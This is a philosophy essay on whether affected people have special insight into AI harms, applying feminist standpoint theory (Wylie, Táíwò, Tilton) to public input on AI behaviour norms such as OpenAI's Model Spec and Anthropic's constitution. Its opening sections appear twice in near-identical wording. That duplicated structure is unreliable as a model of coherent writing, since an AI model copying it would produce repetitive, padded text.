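# Achieved and automatic epistemic privilege in arguments for public input on AI norms

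## Standpoint arguments for asking affected people about AI behaviour norms

AI behaviour norms are the rules for how an AI system should respond, including what it refuses, what it volunteers, when it takes a request at face value and when it brings up something the person did not ask about. Some are published, such as those in the Model Spec from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and the constitution from Anthropic, which makes Claude. Others exist only as habits a model has learned because its developer paid people to score its answers, usually using a rating guideline, and trained it towards the answers that scored well.

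Company staff write most of these norms. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can comment or propose changes, dozens have contributed text, and a group drawn from several departments approves the final version. Outsiders contribute through feedback forms, published criticism and some deliberate efforts to collect what the company calls democratic inputs. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganised the document around five values (faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, care). The order of authority hardly changed. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI drafts the text and sets the limits, developers steer their applications within those limits, users steer within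 the limits developers leave them, and the public may send in opinions.

Anthropic's arrangement is similar. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, count several Claude models among the document's authors and thank external reviewers. The outside experts who helped came from fields such as law, psychology and philosophy, according to ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*. Those are kinds of professional training, and it is unclear whether Anthropic chose anyone for their lived experience. The choice of authors matters because Anthropic uses the constitution at various stages of training, and Claude draws on it to produce synthetic training data.

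The learned norms also come from a narrow group. Peter and Devlin (2025) note in *Decentralising LLM Alignment* that the OpenAI researchers who described the company's rating-based training method in 2022 acknowledged fitting the model to "a specific human reference group", meaning themselves and their labellers. Peter and Devlin read the research as suggesting that hiring more varied labellers helps less than one might hope, because workers under pressure tend to give the answers they think the client wants.

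### The bare argument

Many people think outsiders should have a larger part in this. Public input is any process that brings people from outside the developer into the making of behaviour norms, and one common reason for it goes like this:

1. Developers miss some of the harms their systems do.
2. The people whom those harms affect see them.
3. So developers should ask those people when they set the norms.

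The people in the second line are affected users, meaning people whose lives an AI system's behaviour touches, especially those it may harm.

The first premise requires only that developers miss some harms. Peter and Devlin collect kinds of harm that people outside the reference group suffer, such as a model using degrading terms for a marginalised group, reducing a complicated identity to a stereotype, or repeatedly leaving a group's view out of its account of history. They argue from existing literature and do not test whether members of such groups notice these harms before developers do. But OpenAI more or less concedes that developers miss some. The company lists confusions and failures that the public reports among the usual causes of a revision, and it admits that nobody can hold the full set of model behaviours and their consequences in their head.

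A related argument does not need the second premise. Peter and Devlin want participation mainly because it would move power away from a few companies, and someone could also think that people deserve a say over rules that govern them even if they see nothing that the developer misses. These reasons concern power or fairness, whereas the bare argument is about knowledge and so depends on the claim that affected people see the harms.

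That claim is ambiguous, and what a developer should do to act on it depends on the reading. If belonging to an affected group is enough to see the harm, the developer can ask any member. If belonging only improves the odds, the developer needs to ask several members and have some way of checking what they report. If people come to see the harm by working through their experience with others, the developer has to find people who have done that work or pay for the time to do it. These plans differ a good deal in cost and would involve different people.

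Feminist standpoint theory offers the best-developed account of the difference between achieved and automatic epistemic privilege. It is a family of views holding that power relations shape what people know, and that inquiry often benefits from starting with the lives of people with little power.

### From the proletariat to women's lives

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* traces the theory back to Hegel, whose story of master and slave suggested that oppression is easier to understand from the slave's side. Marx added the idea of ideology, the beliefs that make an unjust arrangement look natural. The Hungarian Marxist Georg Lukács combined these ideas in an essay of 1922, and Wylie and Sismondo (2015) summarise his reasoning in *Standpoint Theory, in Science*. Capitalists tend to accept their position as natural and just, since they made the system and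 it leaves them feeling in charge. Workers keep running into arbitrary structures that take that feeling away. They experience the gap between how the system treats people and how it is justified, which gives them the means to recognise that the system is a product of history and could have been otherwise. Lukács credits workers with the *potential* to see this, and his argument does not imply that every worker already does.

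From the 1970s, several feminist scholars applied the argument to women. The sociologist Dorothy Smith described a split in the lives of women sociologists between the concepts of a discipline that men had built around men's experience and the women's own domestic work. The political philosopher Nancy Hartsock put the sexual division of labour where Marxists had put wage labour, and argued that women's caring and household work gave them a position from which to see how the arrangement operates. The philosopher of science Sandra Harding advised researchers to start from women's lives, which she expected to give a less distorted picture of men's lives as well. She also insisted that nobody gets a feminist standpoint simply by claiming one. Patricia Hill Collins, another sociologist, wrote about Black women as "outsiders within", for example domestic workers who learned the private business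 of white households while living in a community that saw the world quite differently. Her work also made it harder to talk as though all women shared one position.

The best-known objection to standpoint theory is Susan Hekman's. In 1997 she complained that standpoint theorists kept saying that research which starts from oppressed women's lives gives a more objective account of society, but never argued for it. *Why Standpoint Matters* (Wylie 2003) restates the theory, partly in reply to Hekman, and most later discussion of the distinctions that matter here can start from that restatement.

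Wylie, a philosopher of science, begins by saying that a viable standpoint theory must not assume essentialism or automatic epistemic privilege. Essentialism is the idea that a group such as women has a fixed nature that explains how its members think. Automatic epistemic privilege is the idea that people in oppressed positions know more, or know better, just because they occupy those positions. She doubts that any standpoint theorist ever held either view, and twelve years later Wylie and Sismondo still find it difficult to name one who did.

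Wylie answers Hekman by changing what "objective" means. Hekman wanted a foundation that would certify some knowers as better in general. Wylie treats objectivity as a family of good qualities in a claim: detailed fit with the evidence, application across many cases, internal consistency, agreement with what else people have established, and explanatory power. No claim can have all of these to the full. Detailed fit with a local situation often means less breadth, and which quality should count for more depends on what the inquiry is for. When Wylie says that a social position brings an advantage, she means that, for a particular question, people in that position are likely to produce claims that do better on the qualities that matter for that question. Anyone can check whether this is so, and it may not be true for another question. She also denies that a knower has to be neutral to reach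 objective results. A person with a stake in the matter may look for evidence that nobody else thought worth finding.

Wylie's account makes the bare argument more precise. On this account, "affected people see the harms" is neither true nor false in general, so anyone making the claim has to specify which people and which harms, and then check whether it holds.

### Terms

Standpoint theorists usually bundle several claims together, and each claim needs its own name.

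A *social location* is a person's position in a social structure, which shapes what they encounter and notice. Wylie includes in it the material conditions of someone's life, their relations at work and at home, and the concepts they have for describing these. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy borrows an illustration from Terri Elliot, in which one person approaches a building and sees the entrance, while another, in a wheelchair, sees a great stack of stairs and no ramp.

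A wheelchair user doesn't need a theory to notice that stairs block her way. A *standpoint* is more than this kind of noticing. It is a critical understanding of how social positions and power shape knowledge, which people develop from a social location but do not get automatically by occupying it. The wheelchair user would have a standpoint, or a share in one, if she and others had worked out why architects kept designing for people who walk, and why she had long thought of the stairs as her own problem.

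The *situated knowledge thesis* is the claim that social location shapes and limits what people know. It applies to everyone, including developers, and does not rank anyone above anyone else. It supports the first premise of the bare argument, since a company's staff share much of their social location and will tend to share blind spots, but it does not support the second premise.

The *inversion thesis* is the stronger claim that marginalised people tend to be better placed to know how their own marginalisation works. Here, *epistemic advantage* means what their location tends to give them, which may be more relevant evidence or more skill in using it.

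The *achievement thesis* is the claim that people reach a standpoint only through political or intellectual struggle. Feminists did much of this work in consciousness-raising groups, where women compared experiences and looked for patterns. *Epistemic privilege* is the better understanding that comes with an achieved standpoint. The *automatic privilege thesis*, which Wylie rejects, is the claim that members of a marginalised group know more or better simply because they are members.

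The second premise can therefore mean automatic privilege, inversion, or achievement. People usually state it without "tend to" and without mentioning any work needed to gain the privilege, so it sounds most like automatic privilege, which standpoint theorists reject. I suspect few people who use the premise would defend that version if pressed.

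## Standpoint arguments for asking affected people about AI behaviour norms

AI behaviour norms are the rules for how an AI system should respond, including what it refuses, when it accepts a request as stated, and when it raises something the person did not ask about. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes some of these rules in its Model Spec, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, publishes some in a constitution. Others exist only as habits that a model has learned. Developers pay people to score a model's answers, usually using a rating guideline, and train the model towards answers that score well.

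Company staff write most of these norms. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a process in which any employee can comment or propose changes, dozens have contributed text, and a group drawn from several departments approves the final version. Outsiders contribute through feedback forms, published criticism and some efforts to collect what the company calls democratic inputs. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (29 October 2026) announced that the company had reorganised the document around five values (faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, care), but the order of authority hardly changed. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI drafts the text and sets the limits, developers steer their applications within those limits, users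 steer within the room that remains, and the public may send in opinions.

Anthropic's arrangement is similar. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) list several Claude models as co-authors and thank external reviewers. The outside experts who helped came from fields such as law, psychology and philosophy, according to ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*. Those are kinds of professional training, and it remains unclear whether Anthropic chose anyone for their lived experience. The choice of authors matters because Anthropic uses the constitution at various stages of training, and Claude draws on it to produce synthetic training data.

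The learned norms also come from a narrow group of people. Peter and Devlin (2025), in *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, note that the OpenAI researchers who described the company's rating-based training method in 2022 openly said they had fitted the model to "a specific human reference group", meaning themselves and their labellers. Peter and Devlin read the research as showing that hiring more varied labellers helps less than one might hope, because workers under pressure tend to give the answers they think the client wants.

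### The bare argument

Many people think outsiders should have a larger part in this. Public input is any process that brings people from outside the developer into the making of behaviour norms, and one common reason for it goes like this:

1. Developers miss some of the harms their systems do.
2. The people whom those harms affect see them.
3. So developers should ask those people when they set the norms.

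The people in the second line are affected users, meaning people whose lives an AI system's behaviour touches, especially those it may harm.

The first premise requires only that developers miss some harms. Peter and Devlin describe kinds of harm to people outside the reference group: a model uses degrading terms for a marginalised group, reduces a complicated identity to a stereotype, or repeatedly leaves a group's view out of its account of history. They argue from existing literature and do not test whether members of such groups notice these harms before developers do. But OpenAI more or less concedes that some harms are missed. It lists confusions and failures that the public reports among the usual causes of a revision, and it admits that nobody can hold the full set of model behaviours and their consequences in their head.

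Some arguments for participation don't need the second premise. Peter and Devlin want participation mainly because it would move power away from a few companies. Someone could also think that people deserve a say over the rules that govern them, even if they see nothing that the developer misses. These arguments are about power or fairness, whereas the bare argument is about knowledge and so depends on the claim that affected people see the harms.

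That claim is ambiguous in a way that matters to a developer who acts on it. If belonging to an affected group is enough to see the harm, the developer can ask any member. If belonging only improves the odds, the developer needs to ask a number of members and check what they report. If people come to see the harm by working through their experience with others, the developer has to find people who have done that work or pay for the time in which they could do it. The claim seems to support all three plans, although they differ a good deal in cost and would involve different people.

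The best-developed account of the difference between achieved and automatic epistemic privilege comes from feminist standpoint theory. This is a family of views that hold that power relations shape what people know, and that inquiry often does well to start from the lives of people with little power.

### From the proletariat to women's lives

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* traces the theory back to Hegel, whose story of master and slave suggested that oppression is easier to understand from the slave's side. Marx added an account of ideology, the beliefs that make an unjust arrangement look natural. The Hungarian Marxist Georg Lukács combined these ideas in a 1922 essay, and *Standpoint Theory, in Science* (Wylie and Sismondo 2015) summarises his reasoning. Capitalists tend to accept their position as natural and just, since they made the system and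 it leaves them with a sense of being in charge. Workers keep running into arbitrary structures that take that sense away. They experience the gap between how the system treats people and how it is justified, which gives them the means to recognise that the system is a product of history and could have been different. Lukács credits workers with the potential to recognise this, and his argument does not imply that every worker already has.

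From the 1970s, several feminist scholars applied the argument to women. The sociologist Dorothy Smith described how women in her field were split between the concepts of a discipline that men had built around men's experience and the domestic work waiting at home. The political philosopher Nancy Hartsock replaced the Marxist focus on wage labour with the sexual division of labour, and treated women's caring and household work as the position from which one could see how that division operates. The philosopher of science Sandra Harding advised researchers to start from women's lives, which she expected to give a less distorted picture of men's lives as well. She also insisted that nobody gets a feminist standpoint simply by claiming one. The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins wrote about Black women as "outsiders within", for example domestic workers who learned the private business of white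 households while living in a community that saw the world differently. Her work also made it harder to treat all women as sharing one position.

Susan Hekman made the best-known objection in 1997. She complained that standpoint theorists kept saying that research which starts from oppressed women's lives gives a more objective account of society, but never argued for it. *Why Standpoint Matters* (Wylie 2003) restates the theory partly in reply.

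Wylie, a philosopher of science, begins by saying that a viable standpoint theory must not assume essentialism or automatic epistemic privilege. Essentialism is the idea that a group such as women has a fixed nature that explains how its members think. Automatic epistemic privilege is the idea that oppressed people know more, or know better, just because of their social position. She doubts that any standpoint theorist ever held either view, and twelve years later Wylie and Sismondo still find it difficult to name one who did.

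Wylie answers Hekman by changing what "objective" means. Hekman wanted a foundation that would certify some knowledge as better in general. Wylie treats objectivity as a family of good qualities in a claim: detailed fit with the evidence, breadth across cases, internal coherence, agreement with other established knowledge, and explanatory power. No claim can have all of these to the full. A claim that fits a local situation in detail often applies less broadly, and which quality should count for more depends on the purpose of the inquiry. So when Wylie says that a social position brings an advantage, she means that people in that position are likely to produce claims that do better on the qualities that matter for a particular question. Others can check whether they do, and the advantage may not hold for the next question. She also denies that people have to be neutral to reach objective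 results, since someone with a stake in the matter may look for evidence that nobody else thought worth finding.

Wylie's account makes the bare argument more precise. On this account, nobody can say in general whether affected people see the harms. One has to specify which people and which harms, and then investigate.

### Terms

Standpoint theorists usually bundle several claims together, and each claim needs its own name.

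A *social location* is a person's position in a social structure, which shapes what they encounter and notice. Wylie includes in it the material conditions of the person's life, their relations at work and at home, and the concepts they have for describing these. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Terri Elliot. A person who walks up to a building sees the entrance, while a person who approaches it in a wheelchair sees a great stack of stairs and no ramp.

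A wheelchair user does not need a theory to notice that stairs block her way. But a *standpoint* is a critical understanding of how social positions and power shape knowledge. People develop it from a social location, but do not get it just by being in that location. The wheelchair user would share in a standpoint if she and others had worked out why architects kept designing for people who walk, and why she had long thought of the stairs as her own problem.

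The *situated knowledge thesis* is the claim that social location shapes and limits what people know. It applies to everyone, including developers, and doesn't rank anyone above anyone else. Because a company's staff are likely to share much of their social location and some of its blind spots, the thesis lends support to the first premise of the bare argument, but it doesn't support the second.

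The *inversion thesis* is the stronger claim that marginalised people tend to be better placed to know how their own marginalisation works. Here, *epistemic advantage* means what their location tends to give them, which may be more relevant evidence or more skill in using it.

The *achievement thesis* is the claim that people reach a standpoint only through political or intellectual struggle. Feminists carried out much of this struggle in consciousness-raising groups, where women compared experiences and looked for patterns. *Epistemic privilege* is the better understanding that comes with an achieved standpoint. The *automatic privilege thesis*, which Wylie rejects, is the claim that members of a marginalised group know more or better simply because they are members.

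People can have an epistemic advantage without the privilege of an achieved standpoint, and Wylie gives an example from archaeology. As women entered the field in numbers, some began asking about gender in past societies, a subject their colleagues had neglected. Their questions upset assumptions in nearly every part of the discipline. Yet almost half of the people at the first conference on the archaeology of gender, in 1989, disavowed any affiliation with feminism. Wylie thinks their position as women in a masculine field had sensitised them to the questions without making them feminists.

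The second premise can therefore mean automatic privilege, inversion, or achievement. People usually state it without "tend to" and without mentioning the work of achieving a standpoint, so it sounds most like automatic privilege, which standpoint theorists reject. Probably few of the people who use the premise would defend that version if pressed.

Authors use these terms differently, so quotations need care. Wylie uses "advantage" and "privilege" for much the same thing, while Wylie and Sismondo write of "advantages (not privilege)". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy has its own list of three principal claims. The first two are roughly situated knowledge and inversion, but the third is a rule of method, that research should begin with the lives of the marginalised. Achievement appears only later, in the definition of a standpoint. The entry uses "perspective" for what a person has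 through social location alone, whereas Wylie sometimes uses "standpoint" for this too. The entry also attributes epistemic privilege to marginalised locations themselves in one passage and denies in another that location gives any. The inversion thesis as defined above is narrower than Wylie and Sismondo's version, which also covers social relations generally and other phenomena.

### A controlling partner

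A hypothetical case makes the choice between these readings easier to think about. A woman tells an AI assistant that her partner finds her difficult. He reads her messages and controls her money, giving her some when he thinks she needs it. They quarrel whenever she objects. She wants fewer quarrels, so she asks how to be less "difficult".

One possible norm is that the assistant should answer the question as asked, with advice on picking a calm moment, listening and letting small things go. Another is that it should point out that reading a partner's messages and rationing her money are ways of controlling her, and that her objections to them don't show that she is difficult.

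OpenAI's October revision bears directly on this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passage. OpenAI warns there against a model that follows instructions only literally, and equally against one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" and so puts its own judgment in place of the user's. The model should consider how she might respond to relevant information or to consequences she has overlooked, and it may raise these and help her reflect, but it must not treat its forecast of her eventual decision as a decision she has made. The illustration is an angry email that the sender might regret. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons at once and so teach little about difficult cases. (OpenAI also said that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new text, as CNA's *OpenAI says human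 intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported.)

Applied to the woman's question, the passage seems to favour a middle course, in which the assistant gives some help with the quarrels and also raises the messages and the money. But somebody has to know already that the messages and the money are relevant. A developer who has only met ordinary domestic friction might see them as background. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that violence itself was once seen as a normal part of marriage, and in some places still is, and credits feminist standpoints with the concepts that helped to change this.

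The woman's partner reads her messages, so he may well read her conversation with the AI too. If the AI tells her plainly that he is controlling her, he could find that reply the same evening. Someone who has lived with such a partner might immediately see this risk, which a developer who thinks plain speaking is the braver norm might miss.

Whose advice should the developer seek? The woman herself is an affected user, and she might well say that the assistant should answer her question. A second woman left a man like this a year ago and has never discussed it with anyone. She knows what he checked on her phone and how much peace an apology brought, but she may still believe she was just unlucky. Others have met in a group for months, heard member after member describe the same phone checks and rationed money, and named the pattern. A counsellor who has never been through any of it may have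 sat with that group and learned to see what its members see. Standpoint theorists allow people from outside the marginalised position to help reach a shared critical understanding.

On the automatic privilege thesis, the first woman's testimony is as good as the group's because both belong to the category. The inversion thesis gives the developer a reason to consult the second woman, particularly about phones and apologies, but to expect less from her on why such men are common. On the achievement thesis, the group has a standpoint that neither woman has yet, and the counsellor may partly share it. A developer told only to "ask affected people" therefore has a problem, because the first woman and the group may well recommend opposite norms.

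## Automatic privilege: the claim that membership alone gives insight

A developer who asks one member of an affected group about a harm and treats the answer as settled is relying on the automatic privilege thesis, which is the claim that members know more or better just because they belong to the group. The thesis doesn't specify whom they know more than or about what, so people can switch between quite different claims without noticing.

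The *universal* version is that every member knows more about the group's oppression than any outsider does. The *comprehensive* version is that members know better on every question, not only those about their oppression. The *exclusive* version is that only members can know certain important things about their oppression.

The universal version makes membership sufficient for superior knowledge, and the exclusive version makes it necessary. Someone can accept either without the other, for instance by holding that only women can understand sexism but that many women don't. The inversion thesis is weaker than these because it concerns what members tend to know, so it can be true despite many exceptions.

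The comprehensive version is the easiest to dismiss. A wheelchair user may notice at once that an assistant's travel advice assumes people can climb stairs, but using a wheelchair doesn't teach her how the assistant should answer a question about tax. Wylie rejects both the universal and comprehensive versions when she calls the advantage of a marginalised position "neither automatic nor all encompassing". The universal version takes longer to answer because there is a tempting argument for it.

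### From experience to knowledge

The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Every member of the group has experiences of oppression that outsiders lack.
2. Anyone who has such an experience knows it for what it is.
3. Anyone who knows it for what it is knows how the oppression works, including what causes it and what would help.
4. So every member knows more about the group's oppression than any outsider.

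The first premise is true of many members of many groups, but the argument needs it to be true of all of them. In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò describes a conversation with Helen, a freelance journalist who had dropped a story because she didn't know what it was like to be Black. She offered him her notes. Táíwò is Black, but he was a professor and hadn't grown up in the kind of poor, segregated neighbourhood she had in mind. The rules they were both following gave him authority over an experience neither of them had had.

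The second premise fails when people have no concept for what is happening to them. Before feminists had the term "sexual harassment", a woman whose boss harassed her had no name for the experience. Wylie (2012), in *Feminist Philosophy of Science*, discusses the case of Carmita Wood, whose legal battle helped to form the concept. Women who compared notes in those years often described a shock of recognition when they learned that what each had thought happened only to her had happened to the others too. They would hardly have been shocked if having the experience had been enough to understand it.

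Wylie cites the philosopher Uma Narayan against the third premise. Narayan thinks that oppressed people have privileged knowledge of daily life under oppression, but may lack a detailed account of its causes because oppression often includes keeping people out of education. Wylie gives the example of workers in the assembly plants of the Maquiladoras district. They know intimately how managers use work discipline to extract profit, but they may not know enough about international capital to explain why the factory came from West Virginia, or why it might leave for Indonesia. Something similar applies to AI behaviour norms. A norm covers a very large number of conversations, and a woman may know exactly how her own partner would react to a reply without knowing how common such partners are.

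Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow. Outsiders might learn the same things another way, as a counsellor does by listening to many women with controlling partners. To rule this out, a defender would have to add the exclusive version as a further premise.

The modest point remains that people usually know more about things they have lived through. Tilton (2024), in *That's Above My Paygrade*, observes that in this sense a car mechanic knows more about cars and a French person knows more about French culture. This is a good reason to talk to mechanics, but it doesn't mean they are always right about cars.

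### Members who disagree, and members who believe their oppressors

If two members of a group contradict each other about their oppression, at least one of them is wrong, and an outsider who rejects the mistaken claim is better informed on that point than the member who makes it. So the universal version fails for any question on which members disagree, and members of large groups disagree about many things.

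Tilton gives the example of Susan Brownmiller, a feminist who argued in a 1975 book that rape is a means of social control and not just random violence. The activist and scholar Angela Davis pointed out that Brownmiller also tended to fall back on the myth that Black men are especially likely to rape. Davis argued that this myth strengthens another, that Black women are promiscuous, and Tilton adds that it makes Black women's reports of assault seem less credible. Both women were writing about sexual violence against women, but being women did not bring them to the same understanding of it.

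A defender could reply that the relevant group was Black women, which excludes Brownmiller. But Black women also disagree with each other. The defender can keep narrowing the group until everyone in it agrees, but then agreement defines the group, so membership can't explain why its members agree.

The same episode counts against the exclusive version. The historian Gerda Lerner, who was white like Brownmiller, had criticised the myth three years earlier, which shows that a white woman could understand the point. Lerner credited Black women with having seen the connection clearly and early, so they may still have had a head start.

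Members of a group can even disagree about whether their position taught them anything. Wylie thinks it did for the women who began asking about gender in archaeology. Several prominent advocates of gender archaeology have since complained that feminist associations compromised the research, and they defend an ideal of impartiality under which the researcher's position shouldn't matter. Wylie and these archaeologists can't both be right about where the insight came from, and there are women in the profession on both sides.

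Some members of oppressed groups accept the beliefs that harm them. Bad ideology, meaning widely shared beliefs and habits that hide or excuse oppression, affects the people who suffer from oppression as well as those who benefit. For example, a woman with a controlling partner might ask an AI assistant how to be less "difficult". She has extensive experience of his control, but she has adopted his explanation of it. Tilton objects that the automatic privilege thesis can't account for people like her.

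Outsiders should be careful with this objection, because people who seem to accept their oppression may be pretending. Wylie discusses a novel by Barbara Neely in which Blanche, a Black domestic worker, watches an old family servant flatter his white employers. She finds it pitiful if he means it, but reflects that a Black man in America couldn't have lived that long by being a fool. Still, some people do mean it, and one sincere case refutes the universal version of the claim. A defender might say that the woman with the controlling partner knows more than any outsider, in the sense that she has more evidence about him. But she can have more evidence and still be badly wrong about what it shows, so knowing more in this sense gives the developer no reason to adopt her view of the norm.

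A different problem comes from people who claim oppression on weak grounds. Incels are men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate, and many of them blame women for it. According to Jacobin's *What Incels Learned From Feminism*, incels think feminists control culture and politics, while many feminists see incels as misogynists angry about losing male privilege. Both sides appeal to their own experience of marginalisation, and each believes it alone sees the world as it is.

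If membership of an oppressed group is enough for insight, somebody first has to decide which groups are oppressed. Members' own answers can't decide this, because incels will say that they are oppressed. If the defender of automatic privilege accepts their answer, she has to say that incels and feminists both know things that contradict each other. If she rejects it, as she probably should, she is using history, pay data, crime figures or other people's testimony to overrule what members say about their own oppression. That is sensible, but it means she can't also hold that membership alone gives insight. An incel may still know a good deal about loneliness and rejection, and a developer might learn from him how an assistant should talk to lonely men, but his experience gives the developer much less reason to believe his theory of why he is alone.

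Jacobin treats this as a problem for standpoint theory itself, which it accuses of confusing marginality with insight. The accusation is fair against anyone who holds the universal version of the claim, but standpoint theorists say they don't hold it.

### The essentialism objection

The universal version of the claim holds only if all members share something that no outsider has. For women, the obvious candidate is a common female nature or psychology, so critics who think standpoint theory claims automatic privilege usually think it is essentialist too. Wylie rejects both ideas and says that standpoint theorists and their critics do too.

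The charge of essentialism did have some basis. In 1983 Hartsock combined her Marxist argument about women's work with a psychoanalytic account of infancy, in which boys form an identity by separating from a female carer while girls continue to identify with her. The physicist and historian of science Evelyn Fox Keller had already used this account to explain why people associate science with masculinity. She later described the geneticist Barbara McClintock's sympathetic immersion in her maize plants in terms that fitted feminine stereotypes.

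The biologist Stephen Jay Gould replied that plenty of successful male scientists work in the way Keller described. Harding objected that the style of thought Keller and others assigned to women closely resembled the one other writers assigned to Africans of both sexes. African fathers did no more of the child care than European fathers, so the sex of a baby's caregiver couldn't explain the resemblance. Harding thought it more likely that both descriptions came from a contrast with the white European man, whom people treated as the normal knower.

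Wylie concedes that if the early theory is essentialist anywhere, it is here. But Hartsock's Marxist argument doesn't depend on the psychoanalysis. It concerns the work people do and the power others have over them, which can shape many lives in similar ways without making everyone in the group alike. The philosopher Linda Alcoff, whom Wylie follows, thinks critics overlook this possibility because they assume that a social category must either have a fixed essence or be merely a collection of individuals.

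The critics differ in how fully they attribute the two theses to the theory. Hekman mainly complained that an argument was missing. Wylie suspects that people who make this complaint want some group to have a special warrant because they fear that otherwise only competing opinions would remain. In her view, these critics keep finding automatic privilege in the theory because they think the theory would need it.

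Pinnick (2008), in *Science Education for Women*, describes standpoint theory as always some version of the idea that women will make unique contributions to science. She takes it to imply that they have a better view "just because women are marginalized". But a passage she quotes from Harding describes the more limiting social positions as dominant ones that are "critically unexamined", which suggests that examining one's position matters.

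Pinnick also argues that the theory undermines itself, because if science adopted the standpoint of women, women would stop being marginalised and would lose the advantage that was the reason for adopting it. This objection seems weak even against the universal version. An advantage can be real for as long as its cause lasts, and people don't forget what they learned when their circumstances improve. Her complaint about the lack of evidence is stronger. She could find only one study that came close to testing whether having more women improved science, and she says it demonstrated no causal connection. Wylie can't object to the demand for tests, since she treats every claimed advantage as an empirical question.

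The philosopher Susan Haack (1993) saw no evidence that women have insights into the theory of knowledge that men can't easily get. In her experience, the questions were very hard for men and women alike. Haack (1998) doubted that women have much in common as thinkers, and found it discouraging to hear that they bring special insight because they are oppressed. These are good objections to the comprehensive and universal versions of the claim.

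Haack also rejected proportional representation as a form of diversity in science, arguing that it assumes all women, or all Black people, think alike. This is a good objection to a panel on AI norms with a single seat for each group. But an organiser who expects women to disagree with each other may want ten of them on a panel for that reason.

The exclusive version has defenders among standpoint theorists, unlike the universal one. Tilton quotes Sharon Crasnow as saying that marginalisation is necessary but not sufficient for epistemic privilege, and finds a similar view in Collins, who described Black women's angle of vision as unavailable to others. Tilton thinks some theorists adopted this position to distance themselves from automatic privilege. But if only marginalised people can have the standpoint, and people without it miss important things, then dominant groups are stuck with their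 ignorance. Tilton objects that this gives them an excuse. Her main example is the philosopher Kate Manne, who justified focusing on straight, white, cisgender women in a book on misogyny by saying she would inevitably make a mess of going further.

A company that accepted the exclusive version could ask affected users for advice about a norm, but its staff could not understand the reasons for the advice. They could only adopt it or ignore it.

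### Deference and elite capture

Adopting another person's judgment because of who they are is deference. Táíwò thinks the core ideas of standpoint theory are fairly innocuous and the trouble lies in the habits people have built on them. He reports that in many academic and activist circles, "listen to the most affected" has more often meant handing the conversation to whoever present best fits the relevant social category, regardless of what that person knows or has lived through. It has seldom meant calling a refugee camp.

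Táíwò's main objection is that a seat in a newsroom, a seminar or a policy meeting is itself an advantage, and people usually get it through earlier advantages. He uses his own life as the example. After 1965, American immigration law favoured skilled workers, and his parents qualified. This helps to explain the money he grew up with, which helps to explain his advanced classes at school and then his university education. He points out that roughly 112,000 Nigerian-Americans have advanced degrees, while 82 million Nigerians live on less than a dollar a day. The same facts that made his prospects unlike those of the people Helen had in mind also made him likely to receive offers to speak for them.

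So deferring to the members who are present leaves out the views of absent members, who differ from them in ways that matter to the question. Táíwò calls the result elite capture, in which a group's most advantaged people control its political agenda and resources, even if they act in good faith.

This would affect public input on AI. For example, a company might advertise an online panel, with several sessions over a month, on how its assistant should talk about relationships. A woman whose partner reads her messages and controls her money is among the least likely to sign up. Some of the women who do will have left such men years ago, and others will never have met one. An organiser who defers to them all because they are women will hear least from the women who most need the norm to be right.

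Táíwò thinks people go on deferring largely for good reasons, though he sees some cynicism too. Deference is often an improvement on what came before, and the person who receives it may well know more than anyone else in the room. It also shows respect to people whom others have ignored or silenced, and they have good reason to value that. Tilton adds the less flattering reason that people in dominant groups can gain credit for their political awareness by announcing the limits of their understanding, without giving anything up.

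Táíwò thinks deference also lets people avoid responsibility. If a norm turns out badly, for example, a developer could point to a panel's approval, even though the developer's own staff chose the members and wrote the options. Táíwò also doubts that suffering teaches much by itself. "Oppression is not a prep school," he writes, and he would bet that humiliation and deprivation damage people more often than they build them up.

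His alternative is to change who is in the room and what they can do there. He gives the example of the water crisis in Flint, Michigan. The emergency manager who oversaw the switch to river water in 2014 was Black, like many of the residents whom the water poisoned. Within a month residents were reporting discoloured water with an alarming smell, while the state's environmental agency insisted that it was safe. To get proof, residents recruited scientists with laboratories and handed out sampling kits to their neighbours. They could tell from living in Flint that something was wrong with the water, but they had to organise to show that it contained lead.

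### Membership as a proxy

The best defence of asking people on the basis of membership is that members are more likely to know the answer, even though membership itself doesn't produce knowledge. Cardiff University's *Zetetic standpoint epistemology* (2024), a blog post on how to conduct an inquiry, starts with an inquirer who knows only which people belong to an oppressed group. Members are more likely to have experienced the oppression, to have a motive for understanding it, and to know others who have experienced it. The inquirer can't observe any of this, but on average she will get more accurate answers by asking a member than by asking an outsider or choosing at random.

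Membership is a proxy, an observable fact that stands in for a less observable one. When the inquirer learns about someone's experiences, motives or contacts, that information mostly replaces what she inferred from membership. If two people belong to the same racial minority and only one has suffered discrimination, she should prefer to hear from that one. A reader asked whether the other person might also be worth hearing, and the bloggers replied that it depends on how that person avoided discrimination. Someone protected by wealth probably has little to add, but someone who has found ways of resisting discrimination may have a lot.

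To see how well gender works as a proxy for experience, suppose that 30 in every 100 women in a recruitment pool have lived with a controlling partner, and 10 in every 100 men. An organiser who fills twenty seats with women picked at random can expect six to have the experience and fourteen to lack it. Twenty men picked at random would include about two who have it. If she asks candidates whether a partner has ever checked their phone or rationed their money, she can fill nearly every seat with people who answer yes, and knowing their gender will then add much less information. Táíwò's point about selection makes the proxy worse. If the women who could best describe such a partner can't attend, the rate among women who apply might be 15 in 100, and she should expect three of the twenty to have the experience.

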